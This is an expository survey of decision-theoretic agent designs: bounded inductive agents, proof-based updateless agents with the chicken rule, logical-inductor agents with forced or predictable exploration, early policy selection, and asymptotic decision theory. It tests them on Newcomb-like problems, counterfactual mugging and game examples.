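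This guarantee does not include a time limit. With the allowance above and no starting wealth, the tenth hypothesis needs more than 10^21 rounds before it can outbid a rival bidding 0.5. An allowance of 1/(√n·i²) also meets the requirements and cuts the wait to under 700 rounds, but it lets bad hypotheses waste more rounds. In an interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld said the designer has to balance these effects.

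The agent also needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. If it ran within their time limit, some hypothesis could work out the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise 1. The agent would never test that hypothesis, so it would fail the coverage condition. (The argument needs infinitely many rounds with at least two options and an estimate below 1.)

Testing everything forever is dangerous in environments with traps. Oesterheld acknowledged to Filan that the agent will occasionally test a disastrous hypothesis. An agent that follows one into Hutter's hell can still satisfy both conditions there by estimating 0 and receiving 0.

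### Guaranteed rewards and one-boxing

The paper's main guarantee applies when, in every round, some option a_t yields a reward of at least L_t *if the agent takes it*, and a program within the hypotheses' time limit can both identify a_t and compute L_t. The agent's average reward is then, in the limit, at least the average of L_t. As with the adversarial offer, this holds because following the hypothesis "take a_t, promise L_t" always yields at least the promised reward. The agent doesn't need a proof that the option is safe. A similar theorem covers options with random rewards. If their means are efficiently computable, the agent's average reward is at least the average of those means. The theorem extends to rewards that only look random to the agent, such as those based on far-off digits of π.

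Oesterheld and colleagues conclude from the first theorem that their agents learn to one-box. If Omega foresees the agent's choice, one-boxing secures $1,000,000, so the agent can reach the guaranteed average only by one-boxing in nearly every round. It still two-boxes occasionally, when it tests some hypothesis again. An Omega that can run the auction foresees those rounds too, so they don't lower the reward in the others.

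The conclusion depends on when Omega makes its prediction. If Omega bases it on the agent's act in the previous round, two-boxing always earns $1,000 more than one-boxing in the current round. A simple hypothesis can use the previous round to compute exactly what two-boxing will pay, and promise that amount. By the same theorem, the agent now moves toward two-boxing, and its income falls to about $1,000 a round.

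### The case against low regret

Oesterheld and colleagues object to the usual demand that external regret per round go to zero. In the adversarial offer, no deterministic agent can meet this demand. An agent that takes a₀ earns ½ when the reward for a₁ is 1, and an agent that takes a₁ earns 0 when the reward for a₀ is ½. Low regret requires randomizing with coins the environment cannot predict. They concede that artificial agents nearly always have such coins, but find it odd for a theory of rational choice to depend on them.

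Their other objection is that low regret can require the agent to earn less, as it does in repeated Newcomb. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent takes option a₁ with probability p. Option a₁ pays ¼ + p/2, and option a₂ pays p/4 more than that. The agent's expected reward is

¼ + p/2 + (1 − p)p/4,

which rises with p all the way from ¼ at p = 0 to ¾ at p = 1. Its regret for not always taking a₂ is p²/4, which rises with p too. An agent that minimizes regret therefore always takes a₂ and earns ¼, the lowest reward available. If the two options instead pay the same ¼ + p/2, every agent has zero regret, including one that earns ¼ when it could have earned ¾.

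The example counts against external regret but not against every kind of comparison, since policy regret would rank these agents correctly. But unlike the auction, policy regret needs a definite answer to what would have happened under another policy.

### Games between two such agents

Two bounded inductive agents can also play a game against each other, each treating it as its decision problem. The paper proves that in the limit, each agent's average reward is at least what it could secure with a single fixed action against the worst reply, provided their hypotheses include the simple ones that always recommend the same action. Conversely, for any mix of joint outcomes that gives both players more than that amount, and for any sets of hypotheses, there are two agents that meet the criterion and whose play settles arbitrarily close to that mix. Bounded inductive agents can therefore learn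 to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though each cares only about the present round.

The proof does this through the timing of tests. Suppose each agent gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Both agents always estimate 0.5 and cooperate in 90 percent of rounds. In the remaining rounds, one agent tests hypotheses that promise more than 0.5 while the other defects. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 for defecting gets 0.2 in every test, so its record worsens, although it would have earned 1 in any of the cooperative rounds. The criterion permits such unrepresentative tests, so the result is a weak reason to expect cooperation.

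Oesterheld told Filan that two exact copies running the auction would learn to cooperate, because whenever a hypothesis that recommends defecting wins in one auction, its twin wins in the other. Cooperation would break down if hypotheses came to recommend defecting in different rounds from their twins. In his experiments, which used fairly simple hypotheses, the agents generally learned to defect.

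### Rewards that arrive later

The delayed Omega defeats the agent because the agent looks only one round ahead. One remedy is to treat a whole episode as a single decision and let hypotheses recommend policies for it, much as batches did for bandit algorithms. Oesterheld also suggested to Filan that the auction could pay each winner the discounted rewards of all later rounds. Oesterheld had not analyzed this in detail, and he expected trouble because a hypothesis with a good long plan has to bid less when a bad hypothesis may win a later round and ruin the plan.

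*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) places the auction in a line of market-based learners that goes back to John Holland's "bucket brigade". In the paper's multi-step version, the winner pays its bid to the previous winner, collects the reward from its own action, and then receives the next winner's bid. Against the delayed Omega, a one-boxer could sell the next bidder a round with a full box, which should fetch far more than the $1,000 the one-boxer gave up. *Economy of Minds* (2026) uses a similar market among prompted language models, and shows that surviving bids approach the value of the best available specialist when a situation recurs with stationary, bounded payoffs. Payoffs are not stationary if Omega's predictions shift with the agent's behavior, so the result does not cover that case.

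### Rewards in branches the agent never sees

These payments can be made only in branches that occur. Suppose a bounded inductive agent faces counterfactual mugging repeatedly, always after the coin has landed heads. Refusing guarantees $0 and paying loses $100, while the $10,000 from the tails branch never enters any hypothesis's record. The theorem on guaranteed rewards implies that the agent must average at least $0, so the share of rounds in which it pays goes to zero.

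Scott Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, had described the same failure in agents that choose by a logical inductor's probabilities. His agent sees a random bit and then takes $5 or $10. When the bit is 1, it also gets a large bonus if a stronger predictor expects it would have taken the $5 on a 0. After seeing a 0, the agent can't get the bonus, and after seeing a 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done on a 0, so it learns to take the $10 nearly always and misses the bonus. Before seeing the bit, it would have wanted to commit to taking the $5 on a 0, and Garrabrant considers wanting to commit in advance a bad sign for any decision theory.

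A designer can get a bounded inductive agent to pay by making it choose between the policies "pay" and "refuse" before each toss. The reward for "pay" is then random with a mean of $4,950, and the theorem on random payoffs implies that the agent averages at least that much. This works because the tosses recur and the agent receives the tails payments. Suppose instead that Omega tosses a coin once, it lands heads, and every later request for $100 refers to that toss. The agent then never receives a tails payment to learn from. To favor paying, it would need a prior that still gives tails its original weight.

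## Proof-based and logical-inductor agents: the chicken rule and forced exploration

Reward learners and bounded inductive agents learn what an option leads to by taking it. An agent that knows the program its world runs on could instead try to prove what each option leads to. Vladimir Slepnev proposed a model of such an updateless agent in 2011, and *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) analyzes it.

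In this model, the world is a program U that runs the agent's program A to get the agent's action, then returns a utility. The agent has the source code of both. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if A() = a, then U() = u", where a is an action and u a utility, and takes the action with the highest proven utility. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express facts about what programs return. If the agent makes observations, it can search for proofs about policies instead of actions.

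Even though such an agent shouldn't need to explore, it can have its own version of the untried lever problem, where a valid proof leads it to avoid the better option.

### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose the agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and U returns the amount it takes. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) considers an agent that looks for a proof of "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", with x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. An agent that searches for long enough always finds such a proof, so it takes the $5 even though the $10 is worth more.

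The reason is Löb's theorem, which covers any statement P for which PA can prove "if P is provable, then P is true". The theorem says that PA can then prove P itself. With □X for "X is provable", this is

□(□P → P) → □P.

Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". The agent's mistake then follows in five steps.

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent will find a proof that the $5 yields more, so it takes the $5.
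2. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The second half is true too, because in logic "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. PA can prove this, since the argument only concerns what two known programs return.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

The claim PA proved about the $10 is true because the agent doesn't take the $10, and the agent doesn't take the $10 because it proved the claim. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Searching for longer doesn't help, because it only makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

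This agent is biased toward the $5, since it takes the $10 only by default. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that searches through proofs from shortest to longest and accepts the first thing it proves about each bill. It takes the $10, because the non-spurious proofs are very short. But if U is an equivalent program that is harder to analyze, those proofs get longer while the spurious ones hardly do, so the agent finds a spurious one first.

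Benson-Tilsen shows that the agent's choice can depend on the order of its search. Suppose the agent tries the possible utilities of each action in a fixed order and keeps the first one it can prove. If PA proves that the agent won't take the $10, then every claim about what the $10 yields is provable, and the agent keeps whichever utility it tried first. An agent that tries $0 first for the $10 bill and $5 first for the $5 bill takes the $5, but if it tries $10 first for the $10 bill, it takes the $10.

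### How the chicken rule blocks the spurious proof

Vladimir Nesov suggested a repair. Before the agent looks for any utilities, it checks for each action whether PA proves that it won't take that action. If it finds such a proof, it takes the action immediately. This is the chicken rule, also known as "playing chicken with the universe".

Suppose PA could still prove that taking the $10 yields $0. PA can also prove from the source code of U that taking the $10 yields $10. Both claims can be true only if the agent doesn't take the $10, so PA would prove that it doesn't. The chicken rule would then make the agent take the $10, and PA would have proved something false. But PA is sound (it proves only truths), so the spurious claim has no proof. The agent finds only the true values and takes the $10.

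The first step of the argument from Löb's theorem now fails, because if P were provable, the agent would take the $10, which would make P false.

With the chicken rule, the agent also one-boxes in Newcomb's problem if Omega predicts by running the agent's program. PA can prove from U's code that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000, and the chicken rule ensures that PA can't prove any other values.

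To apply the rule, the agent has to know when no proof of any length exists. The model therefore gives it a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any given search would ever succeed. Benson-Tilsen also has reservations about the rule because it makes the agent undermine its own self-knowledge, and because an agent that could edit its source code might delete the rule.

But there may be no better option. Benson-Tilsen proves that if an agent searches in a fixed and known order, the only order that guarantees the best action whatever the payoffs is one that tries the highest possible utility first for every action. This amounts to playing chicken, because if the agent could prove that it won't take some action, it could also prove that the action yields the highest possible utility, and it would then take such an action after all.

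### What the agent imagines about the other action

The agent that takes the $10 still has to evaluate taking the $5, which it never does. Under the chicken rule, PA cannot prove that the agent doesn't take the $5, so there are models of PA (mathematical structures in which all the axioms hold) where it does. In these models, which don't include the ordinary whole numbers, the sentence "PA proves that the agent won't take the $5" is true, so the chicken rule makes the agent take it.

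This does no harm in the original problem, where the $5 bill is worth $5 in every model. But suppose the $10 bill becomes worthless if PA proves that the agent won't take it. An agent that always takes the $10 gets $10, because PA cannot prove the false claim that it won't. In every model where an agent with the chicken rule takes the $10, it does so because PA "proves" that it won't, so the bill is worthless. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that taking the $10 yields $0, so it takes the $5.

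The agent gets no sign of its mistake, because it can prove exactly one utility for each bill, just as it can when it reasons correctly. Using axioms stronger than PA can fix this case, but a similar problem can then refer to provability from those axioms.

### When a proof-based agent does as well as possible

A proof-based updateless agent is nevertheless guaranteed to get the best available outcome in the setting of modal agents, whose actions depend on the world only through what is provable about it. The updateless modal agent, modal UDT, goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through its actions in order and takes the first one for which it can prove "if I take this action, I get this outcome". If it finds no such proof for any outcome, it takes a default action.

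The guarantee has two conditions.

- **The problem is provably extensional.** It must be provable, in the logic of provability, that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome.
- **The axioms are true and strong enough.** The agent searches for proofs in PA plus a further true axiom φ, and together these must settle what the best action leads to.

Modal UDT then gets the best outcome that any agent could get on that problem. Everything the agent proves is true, so if it acts on a proof that an action leads to some outcome, it gets that outcome. Its search therefore can't stop at an outcome better than the best one available, and it can't go past the best available one because a proof for that outcome exists.

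*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* strengthens this. On a provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any other modal agent if modal UDT's axioms can prove the other agent's action and the resulting outcome. The extra axiom doesn't have to describe the problem, because each problem has a strong enough statement in the series that begins with "PA is consistent" and "PA does not prove that PA is inconsistent". The result should also hold for agents that use the chicken rule explicitly.

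No single choice of axiom works for every problem. For any modal agent, there is a provably extensional problem that gives the second-best outcome to any agent that acts as that modal agent would, and the best outcome to all other agents.

The first condition also excludes many predictors. Newcomb's problem satisfies it if Omega runs the agent's program, but Omega might instead predict by searching for proofs. For example, one problem could pay if PA proves that the agent takes action a, and another if PA proves that it takes b. An agent that always takes a succeeds at the first, and one that always takes b succeeds at the second. But no modal agent succeeds at both, even though it knows which problem it faces. If PA were inconsistent, everything would be provable in both problems, so a modal agent would act the same way in both. PA can prove this. So if PA also proved that the agent takes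 a in one problem and b in the other, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

### Choosing by market probabilities

Unlike modal UDT, a logical inductor doesn't have to start with a correct program for its world and an oracle for proofs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states that a computable logical inductor exists for any process that lists theorems over time. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues point out in *Logical Induction* (2016) that their algorithm doesn't make decisions, so a designer has to add a rule for choosing actions. The obvious rule is to pick the action with the highest expected utility, using the inductor's probabilities conditional on that action.

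The trouble is that the probability of an outcome B given an action A is

P(B | A) = P(B and A) / P(A).

If the market assigns probability 0 to the agent taking the action, this ratio is 0/0. If the probability is nearly 0, tiny errors in the prices cause huge errors in the ratio. Suppose the market gives a probability of 0.001 to "the agent takes the $10" and 0.0009 to "the agent takes the $10 and gets $0". The second price should be 0, so it is off by only 0.0009, but the agent concludes that if it takes the $10, it has a 90 percent chance of getting $0. It then avoids the $10, so the first price stays low.

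Making the agent slightly uncertain about its own behavior doesn't solve this problem. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that is almost sure to go left, and that could go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to turn out terribly, because a damaged agent would do many other things badly. An agent that goes left for this reason learns nothing about what is on the right.

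### Keeping every action possible

One repair is a chicken rule for probabilities, in which the agent takes any action whose probability falls below some threshold ε. A rule that applied only at probability zero could be too weak. Benson-Tilsen notes that in an earlier framework for probabilities over mathematical statements, such a rule might make the probability only infinitely small.

Suppose the agent would always take the $10 without the rule. Whenever the probability that it takes the $5 is below ε, the rule makes it take the $5, and a trader who bought a share in that outcome for less than ε receives $1. Whenever the probability is above ε, the agent takes the $10, and a trader who sold such a share keeps the money. Neither kind of trader can keep profiting forever, so trading keeps the probability close to ε. The agent takes the $5 in about that fraction of rounds, and the market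 can't predict which rounds these will be.

The other repair is to explore at random. In a fraction ε of rounds, the agent picks its action using a pseudorandom source that the market cannot predict. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* builds such a source from statements that refer to their own market price, so that any price the market sets as a prediction makes that prediction wrong. Demski and Garrabrant recommend using the threshold rule to produce exploration, so the two repairs are closely related.

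The chicken rule and forced exploration both keep the denominator P(A) from becoming too small. If P(A) is at least p, and the market is off by at most δ on each of the two prices, the conditional probability is off by at most 2δ/p. With a threshold of 0.01 and price errors of up to 0.0001, the maximum error is 2 percentage points. If the agent instead explores in 1 percent of rounds and picks evenly between two actions, each action is guaranteed a probability of only 0.005, so the maximum error is 4 percentage points. Without a minimum probability, an action could have a probability of 0.0001, and the same price errors could make its estimate worthless.

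Exploration also provides evidence that reduces the price errors. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the answer to each question arrives before the next one comes up, the average gap between the market's probabilities and the truth goes to zero. In a repeated five-and-ten problem, the average prices of "takes the $10 and gets $10" and "takes the $10" each approach the fraction of rounds in which that event happens. The first average divided by the second therefore approaches the fraction of $10 choices that paid $10, which is 1. If the agent takes the $5 in 1 percent of rounds from then on, it earns $9.95 a round on average.

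This guarantee concerns the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues warn that their convergence bounds are poor, so a designer can't use it to predict how many rounds the agent will need.

The market also must not be able to predict when the agent explores. If it could, it would give the neglected action a high probability in exploratory rounds and a probability close to zero in ordinary ones. The agent could then treat ordinary rounds as a separate case, and nothing it learned by exploring would apply to them.

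### Exploring is different from choosing

Unpredictability also causes a problem, because an action the agent takes unexpectedly may have a different result than if the agent took it as a matter of policy, as in Newcomb's problem.

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it. If the agent steals only when it explores, the interviewer may not see the theft coming, or may not think a one-off anomaly is worth punishing. In either case, the agent keeps the goods and the job, and concludes from its records that stealing is worthwhile. If it then makes stealing its normal behavior, it won't get hired again.

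More data won't correct this, because the estimate is accurate for the rounds it comes from. The agent needs an estimate for when others expect the theft, but by design its exploration never creates that situation.

A comment on *Predictable Exploration* describes the chicken rule and forced exploration as cutting the logical links between an agent and whatever predicts it. This can help when the agent is trying to avoid Death in Damascus, but it also cuts links the agent would want to keep, such as a Prisoner's Dilemma partner's ability to foresee that the agent will cooperate.

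### Exploration that predictors can see

In *Predictable Exploration*, Abram Demski proposes exploring in a way that others can foresee. The agent chooses using an earlier market state, P_m, although it has time to compute a later one, P_n. Its exploration is random relative to P_m, so the conditional probabilities stay well defined, but a predictor that can compute for n steps can work out exactly when the agent will explore. If the agent instead used an easily predictable pseudorandom source, its own market would predict the exploration too, and the conditional probabilities would be unreliable again.

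Suppose an agent in repeated Newcomb two-boxes by habit and one-boxes in 1 percent of rounds to explore. If Omega knows only the odds, two-boxing earns $1,000 more than one-boxing, as it did for the reward learners, and the agent has no reason to change. But if Omega can compute P_n, it knows in which rounds the agent will one-box and fills the box only in those rounds. The agent then gets $1,000,000 whenever it one-boxes and $1,000 whenever it two-boxes. Once P_m reflects enough of these rounds, the agent switches to one-boxing.

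It still explores after the switch, now by two-boxing in 1 percent of rounds. The averages it then sees depend on what Omega can foresee.

| Action | Average reward if Omega knows only the odds | Average reward if Omega foresees the exploration |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing (99% of rounds) | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxing (1% of rounds) | $991,000 | $1,000 |

Overall, the agent earns the same amount in both cases. But when Omega foresees the exploration, the loss occurs only in the rounds where the agent two-boxes, so its observations give it a reason to keep one-boxing.

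The method works only if Omega has enough computing power to predict exploration that P_m can't. Otherwise, the exploration looks random to Omega too, and the first column applies again. A smaller m helps weaker predictors foresee the exploration but makes the agent less intelligent. For example, if m is the square root of n, the agent in round 1,000,000 acts on a market that has run for only 1,000 steps.

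Proof-based agents can't easily use the same trick. An early market state can come to trust Omega's predictions without being able to check the reasoning behind them. According to the discussion under *Predictable Exploration*, a proof-based agent would have to stop searching early enough for Omega to prove what it does, but late enough to have verified that Omega's proofs are reliable. It is very unlikely that any search length satisfies both.

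Predictable actions can also be the wrong thing to explore. Suppose the agent plays a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used for the bounded inductive agents. An opponent that foresees cooperation does best by defecting, which leaves the agent with 0. If the opponent foresees defection, it also defects, and the agent gets 0.2, so the agent learns to defect. In Death in Damascus, an agent that predictably goes to either city always meets Death and learns nothing about how well it would do by tossing a coin. Demski therefore suggests exploring whole policies, such as cooperating only to the extent that the opponent is likely to.

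### Exploring less and less often

An agent that explores at a fixed rate keeps losing utility to exploration long after it has learned everything useful. It could instead explore with a probability that falls toward zero, so that the average loss per round also approaches zero.

The probability of exploring must not fall too fast. Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem about average accuracy allows different weights for different rounds, but the weights must add up to infinity. A similar limit applies to exploration, because bets on an untried action count only when the agent takes it. If the agent explores only a few times in total, a trader can make only a limited profit by correcting a false belief about the action, so a logical inductor can keep that belief.

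If an agent explores with probability 1/n² in round n, it can expect only about 1.6 explorations over all time. With probability 1/n, the expected total grows without limit but very slowly, reaching about 14 after a million rounds. With probability 1/√n, it reaches about 2,000 in the same number of rounds.

Even if the exploration probabilities sum to infinity, the estimates may still be inaccurate, because each action's minimum probability now falls toward zero. A price error of 0.001 has a limited effect on the estimate if the agent takes the action 1 percent of the time. If the agent takes it at a rate of 1/n, the same error is as large as the action's probability by round 1,000. The price errors would have to shrink faster than the exploration rate, and the theorem about averages doesn't guarantee that.

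The evidence also goes out of date. If an agent explores with probability 1/n in round n, then after round 1,000,000 it has a 50% chance of not exploring at all in the next million rounds. If a predictor changes its behavior in that time, the agent may keep relying on results that no longer hold.

No exploration rate works well when some actions are traps. If the expected number of random explorations of each action is infinite, the agent will almost surely try every action eventually, including any that are fatal. If the number is finite, the agent may avoid the trap, but it may also keep a false belief about a harmless action forever. Exploring rarely also doesn't protect the agent if the environment penalizes exploration itself, as in the Troll Bridge problem.

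## Selecting a policy early with a logical inductor

An agent that decides everything by an early market state is predictable, but it gets no benefit from running the market longer. *Predictable Exploration* suggested splitting the decision in two, and in late 2017 Abram Demski developed the idea in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. His agent uses an early market state only to choose a policy, which then uses the late market state to choose the action.

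### The two stages

In round n, the agent runs a logical inductor for m = f(n) steps, where f(n) is much smaller than n. Demski's example is f(n) = log(n). The agent uses P_m to pick a program p from a list Π_n. It then runs the inductor up to step n, gives p the state P_n as input, and takes the action that p returns. As formulas:

best_n = argmax over p in Π_n of E_m[ U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p ]

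policy_n = a random member of Π_n if explore_n is true, otherwise best_n

A(n) = policy_n(P_n)

Here E_m is the expected value according to P_m, U(x) is the agent's utility in round x, and "policy(x) = p" means that the agent picks p in round x. The early state P_m serves as the updateless agent's prior, and the late state P_n as its observation.

Suppose the agent earns $1 for correctly naming the n-th digit of π, which P_n contains but P_m doesn't. Under P_m, always naming the same digit has an expected value of about $0.10 a round. The policy "name the digit to which P_n assigns the highest probability" has an expected value of nearly $1, provided P_m reflects enough earlier rounds in which late states got the digit right. The agent therefore picks this policy, even though P_m assigns each digit a probability of about 1/10.

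Most of the useful policies in Demski's examples are simple programs like this one, which rely on P_n for the difficult reasoning. Another is "take the action with the highest expected utility according to P_n", which makes the agent behave like the one-stage agents of the previous section whenever that works best.

The formula refers to an unspecified round x because n may be too large for P_m to handle. If f(n) is log₂ n rounded down, P_20 has to choose the policy for every round from 1,048,576 to 2,097,151. After 20 steps, the market may not yet trade any sentences that mention such long numbers, but it can have reasonable prices for sentences about "a round with m = 20". Demski expects leaving the round unspecified to do little harm, because the policy can still look up the actual round in P_n. He also assumes that even traders with exponential running time can't exploit the inductor,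 which is stronger than the usual requirement that polynomial-time traders can't.

### Exploring policies, and how many to consider

In exploratory rounds, the agent picks a program at random from the list. P_m can't predict this choice, but a predictor with more computing time can, so the agent learns what each policy earns when others expect it.

The list has to grow over time, because otherwise the best policy might never be on it. But a longer list makes the estimates less reliable. If the agent explores in 1 percent of rounds and the list has 1,000 policies, each policy is guaranteed only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being selected in a given round. By the bound in the previous section, price errors of one in a million could then change a policy's estimated success rate by up to 20 percentage points. Since the agent picks the policy with the highest estimate, it will tend to pick one whose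 estimate is too high. If all 1,000 policies have a true success rate of 0.5, the agent could pick one with an estimate of 0.7.

Demski argues that the market will correct this if the list grows slowly enough. Suppose the policies that the agent chooses systematically earn δ less than P_m estimates. A trader may be unable to predict which policy will have the highest estimate, since trading strategies have to be continuous functions of the prices and several estimates may be almost equal. But the trader can pick an ε smaller than δ and bet that every policy with an estimate within ε of the highest is overestimated. No efficient trader can keep making money against a logical inductor, so the overestimation can't last.

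This works only if the trader has time to search the list and ε shrinks as n grows. Demski doesn't calculate how fast the list may grow, but he thinks it quite likely that some rate works.

The rest of the design also lacks proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that their algorithm is a computable logical inductor, but Demski gives only informal arguments that the agent converges to good policies. These arguments concern the long run, and convergence takes considerably longer when f grows slowly.

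### Agent Simulates Predictor

In Newcomb's problem, Omega usually has at least as much computing power as the agent. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has more. It has time to compute P_n, while the predictor can only run its own market for g(n) < n steps. Before it chooses, the agent can therefore work out exactly what the predictor did.

(In the original version for proof-based agents, the agent has more computing time but the predictor has stronger axioms. Logical inductors don't need this distinction, because with enough time they learn to trust the results of stronger axioms.)

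Suppose the predictor puts $1,000,000·q in the opaque box, where q is its probability that the agent will one-box. An agent that chooses actions by P_n already knows q, so two-boxing always looks $1,000 better, and the agent eventually earns about $1,000 a round, as the reward learners did. Ordinary exploration doesn't help, because this predictor can't predict it.

An agent that selects its policy early can do much better. Suppose n is about 1,000,000, the predictor runs for √n steps (about 1,000), and the agent selects its policy after log₂ n steps (about 20). The predictor has enough time to repeat the selection and learn which policy the agent chose, but it can't always tell what that policy will do, because it can't compute P_n.

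| Policy | Predictor's q | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| One-box if a digit known only to P_n is even | ½ | $500,500 |
| Take the best action according to P_n | Near 0 | About $1,000 |
| Always two-box | 0 | $1,000 |

The agent's early state doesn't contain q, but exploration gives it evidence that q follows the policy. It therefore chooses to one-box in a way the predictor can foresee. After computing P_n, the agent knows that the opaque box holds $1,000,000 whatever it does now, but it follows its policy of one-boxing and leaves the extra $1,000.

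If the predictor instead fills the box whenever q is at least 95 percent, the best policy is to one-box with a probability just above that. This earns at most $50 more per round than always one-boxing.

This only works if the agent commits early enough. If it ran its early market for 1,000 steps or more, P_m could already contain a good estimate of q, and two-boxing would then look $1,000 better again.

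### Asymptotic decision theory

Policy selection was an attempt to keep the main success of asymptotic decision theory (ADT), an earlier design from late 2016 that also one-boxes in Agent Simulates Predictor. An ADT agent has a finite list of embedders, functions that take a strategy and return a payoff. Each embedder is a guess about how the agent's situation depends on its strategy.

An embedder F has to pass a "reality filter". As *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes it, the agent inserts its own program into F and checks whether

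|E_t[F(ADT)] − E_t[U]| < δ_t,

where U is the utility it actually gets and δ_t is a tolerance that shrinks to zero. From the embedders that pass, the agent picks the one that offers the highest payoff to the best strategy, and then it plays that strategy. If the payoff turns out lower than expected, the embedder is less likely to pass next time. Like a bounded inductive agent, an ADT agent learns by testing whatever promises the most, so it doesn't need random exploration.

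In Agent Simulates Predictor, the correct embedder puts each strategy in both the agent's place and the predictor's calculation. The strategy "always one-box" then gets $1,000,000, and the agent copies it.

ADT's optimism requires the list of embedders to be finite. Suppose that for every k, the list includes an embedder in which a button gives k electric shocks and then pays out forever. If the real button always gives shocks, the agent keeps pressing it, because after any number of shocks there is still an embedder in which the next press pays out. A comment on the write-up suggests penalizing complicated embedders, as some bandit algorithms do. ADT also doesn't pay in counterfactual mugging.

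ADT's most disputed problem is the game of chicken, where two drivers head toward each other. Each does best by going straight while the other swerves, and both do worst if neither swerves. In *Where Does ADT Go Wrong*, Demski considers two ADT agents playing each other. In one embedder, which he calls the spoofer, the opponent sees whatever strategy the agent is trying out and responds to it, so an agent that always goes straight makes its opponent swerve. The spoofer passes the reality filter because it describes the real situation correctly when the agent's own program is put into it. Both agents optimistically pick the spoofer, go straight and crash.

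According to the improved write-up, this can't continue, because the spoofer keeps predicting that the opponent will swerve and would eventually fail the filter. A reply in the comments describes an embedder that would pass. It correctly predicts a crash for the ADT agent but predicts a high payoff for a different program that also always goes straight. The original paper required embedders to assign similar payoffs to similar behavior, which would exclude this one, so the outcome may depend on whether the agent considers discontinuous embedders.

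ADT's theoretical guarantees are also in doubt. The original paper claimed that the agent's method of choosing a strategy within an embedder does at least as well as any strategy on the agent's list. The improved write-up uses a game to show a gap in the proof. The agent scores 1 if its move matches that of an opponent who copies its probabilities, and 0 otherwise. Always playing either one of the two moves scores 1, but an agent that treats these two strategies as equally good and mixes them evenly scores only ½ on average. The write-up conjectured a different guarantee for a restricted class of embedders, but *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) reports that the game of chicken is a counterexample.

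Policy selection replaces the list of embedders with the early market state, P_m. Like an embedder, the conditional expectations of P_m assign a payoff to each policy, and exploration keeps them accurate. Nobody has to give the agent a list that includes a correct description of its situation.

### Counterfactual mugging with a logical coin

An agent that selects its policy early also pays in counterfactual mugging when the coin is a mathematical fact. Suppose Omega asks for money if a far-off digit of π is odd. P_m gives each parity a probability of ½, so paying has the higher expected value under P_m. The agent selects that policy, learns from P_n that the digit is odd, and pays.

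The agent pays unless P_m assigns a very high probability to the digit being odd. If that probability is p, the expected value of paying is 10,000(1 − p) − 100p dollars, which is positive as long as p is below about 0.99.

The same approach works for the agent that sees a random bit and then takes $5 or $10. When the bit is 1, the agent also gets a bonus, say $100, if a predictor expects it to take the $5 when the bit is 0. According to an early market state, which doesn't contain the bit yet, the policy "take the $5 on 0 and the $10 on 1" is worth ½ × 5 + ½ × 110 = $57.50, compared with $10 for always taking the $10, so the agent selects the first policy.

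Some of Demski's other examples require the agent to be uncertain about stranger things than a digit, such as whether it exists. Suppose an agent's creator runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting to never existing. An agent that knows it exists has no reason to plant anything, since the creator has already decided to run it. The agent will choose to plant only if P_m leaves open whether the creator runs it. If the market receives axioms about the agent or the agent's sensory data from the start, P_m may already imply that the agent exists, and then choosing a slower f doesn't help.

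### How fast should f grow?

All these results depend on f. A slower-growing f leaves more facts unknown when the agent commits to a policy, so it pays in more muggings and one-boxes against weaker predictors. But the agent then chooses its policy using a cruder market. The growth rates differ enormously:

| f(n) | Steps before choosing a policy in round 1,000,000 | Round in which the early market first reaches 1,000 steps |
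|---|---|---|
| n/2 | 500,000 | 2,000 |
| √n | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| log₂ n | About 20 | About 10^301 |
| log₂(log₂ n) | About 4 | 2^(2^1000) |

Suppose the coin in round n takes n^(1/4) steps to compute, which is about 32 steps in round 1,000,000. With f(n) = √n, the early market has enough time to compute the coin, so the agent refuses to pay whenever Omega asks for money. With f(n) = log₂ n, the agent doesn't know the outcome when it selects a policy, so it pays. But if an early market needs 1,000 steps to judge policies sensibly, the second agent has to wait until round 10^301, which no real agent will reach.

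A sufficiently slow f can also make the agent pay because of possibilities that hardly seem worth considering. If Omega says it would have paid $10,000 had 7 been an even number, only an extremely ignorant market would give this any weight. Demski accepts that an agent that pays for easier coins has to take crazier possibilities seriously. He is more concerned that policy selection gives no guidance about where to stop, and for this reason he calls it a "dirty trick". (The choice of f makes no difference in the Troll Bridge problem, which he expects the agent to fail in the end as long as f keeps growing.)

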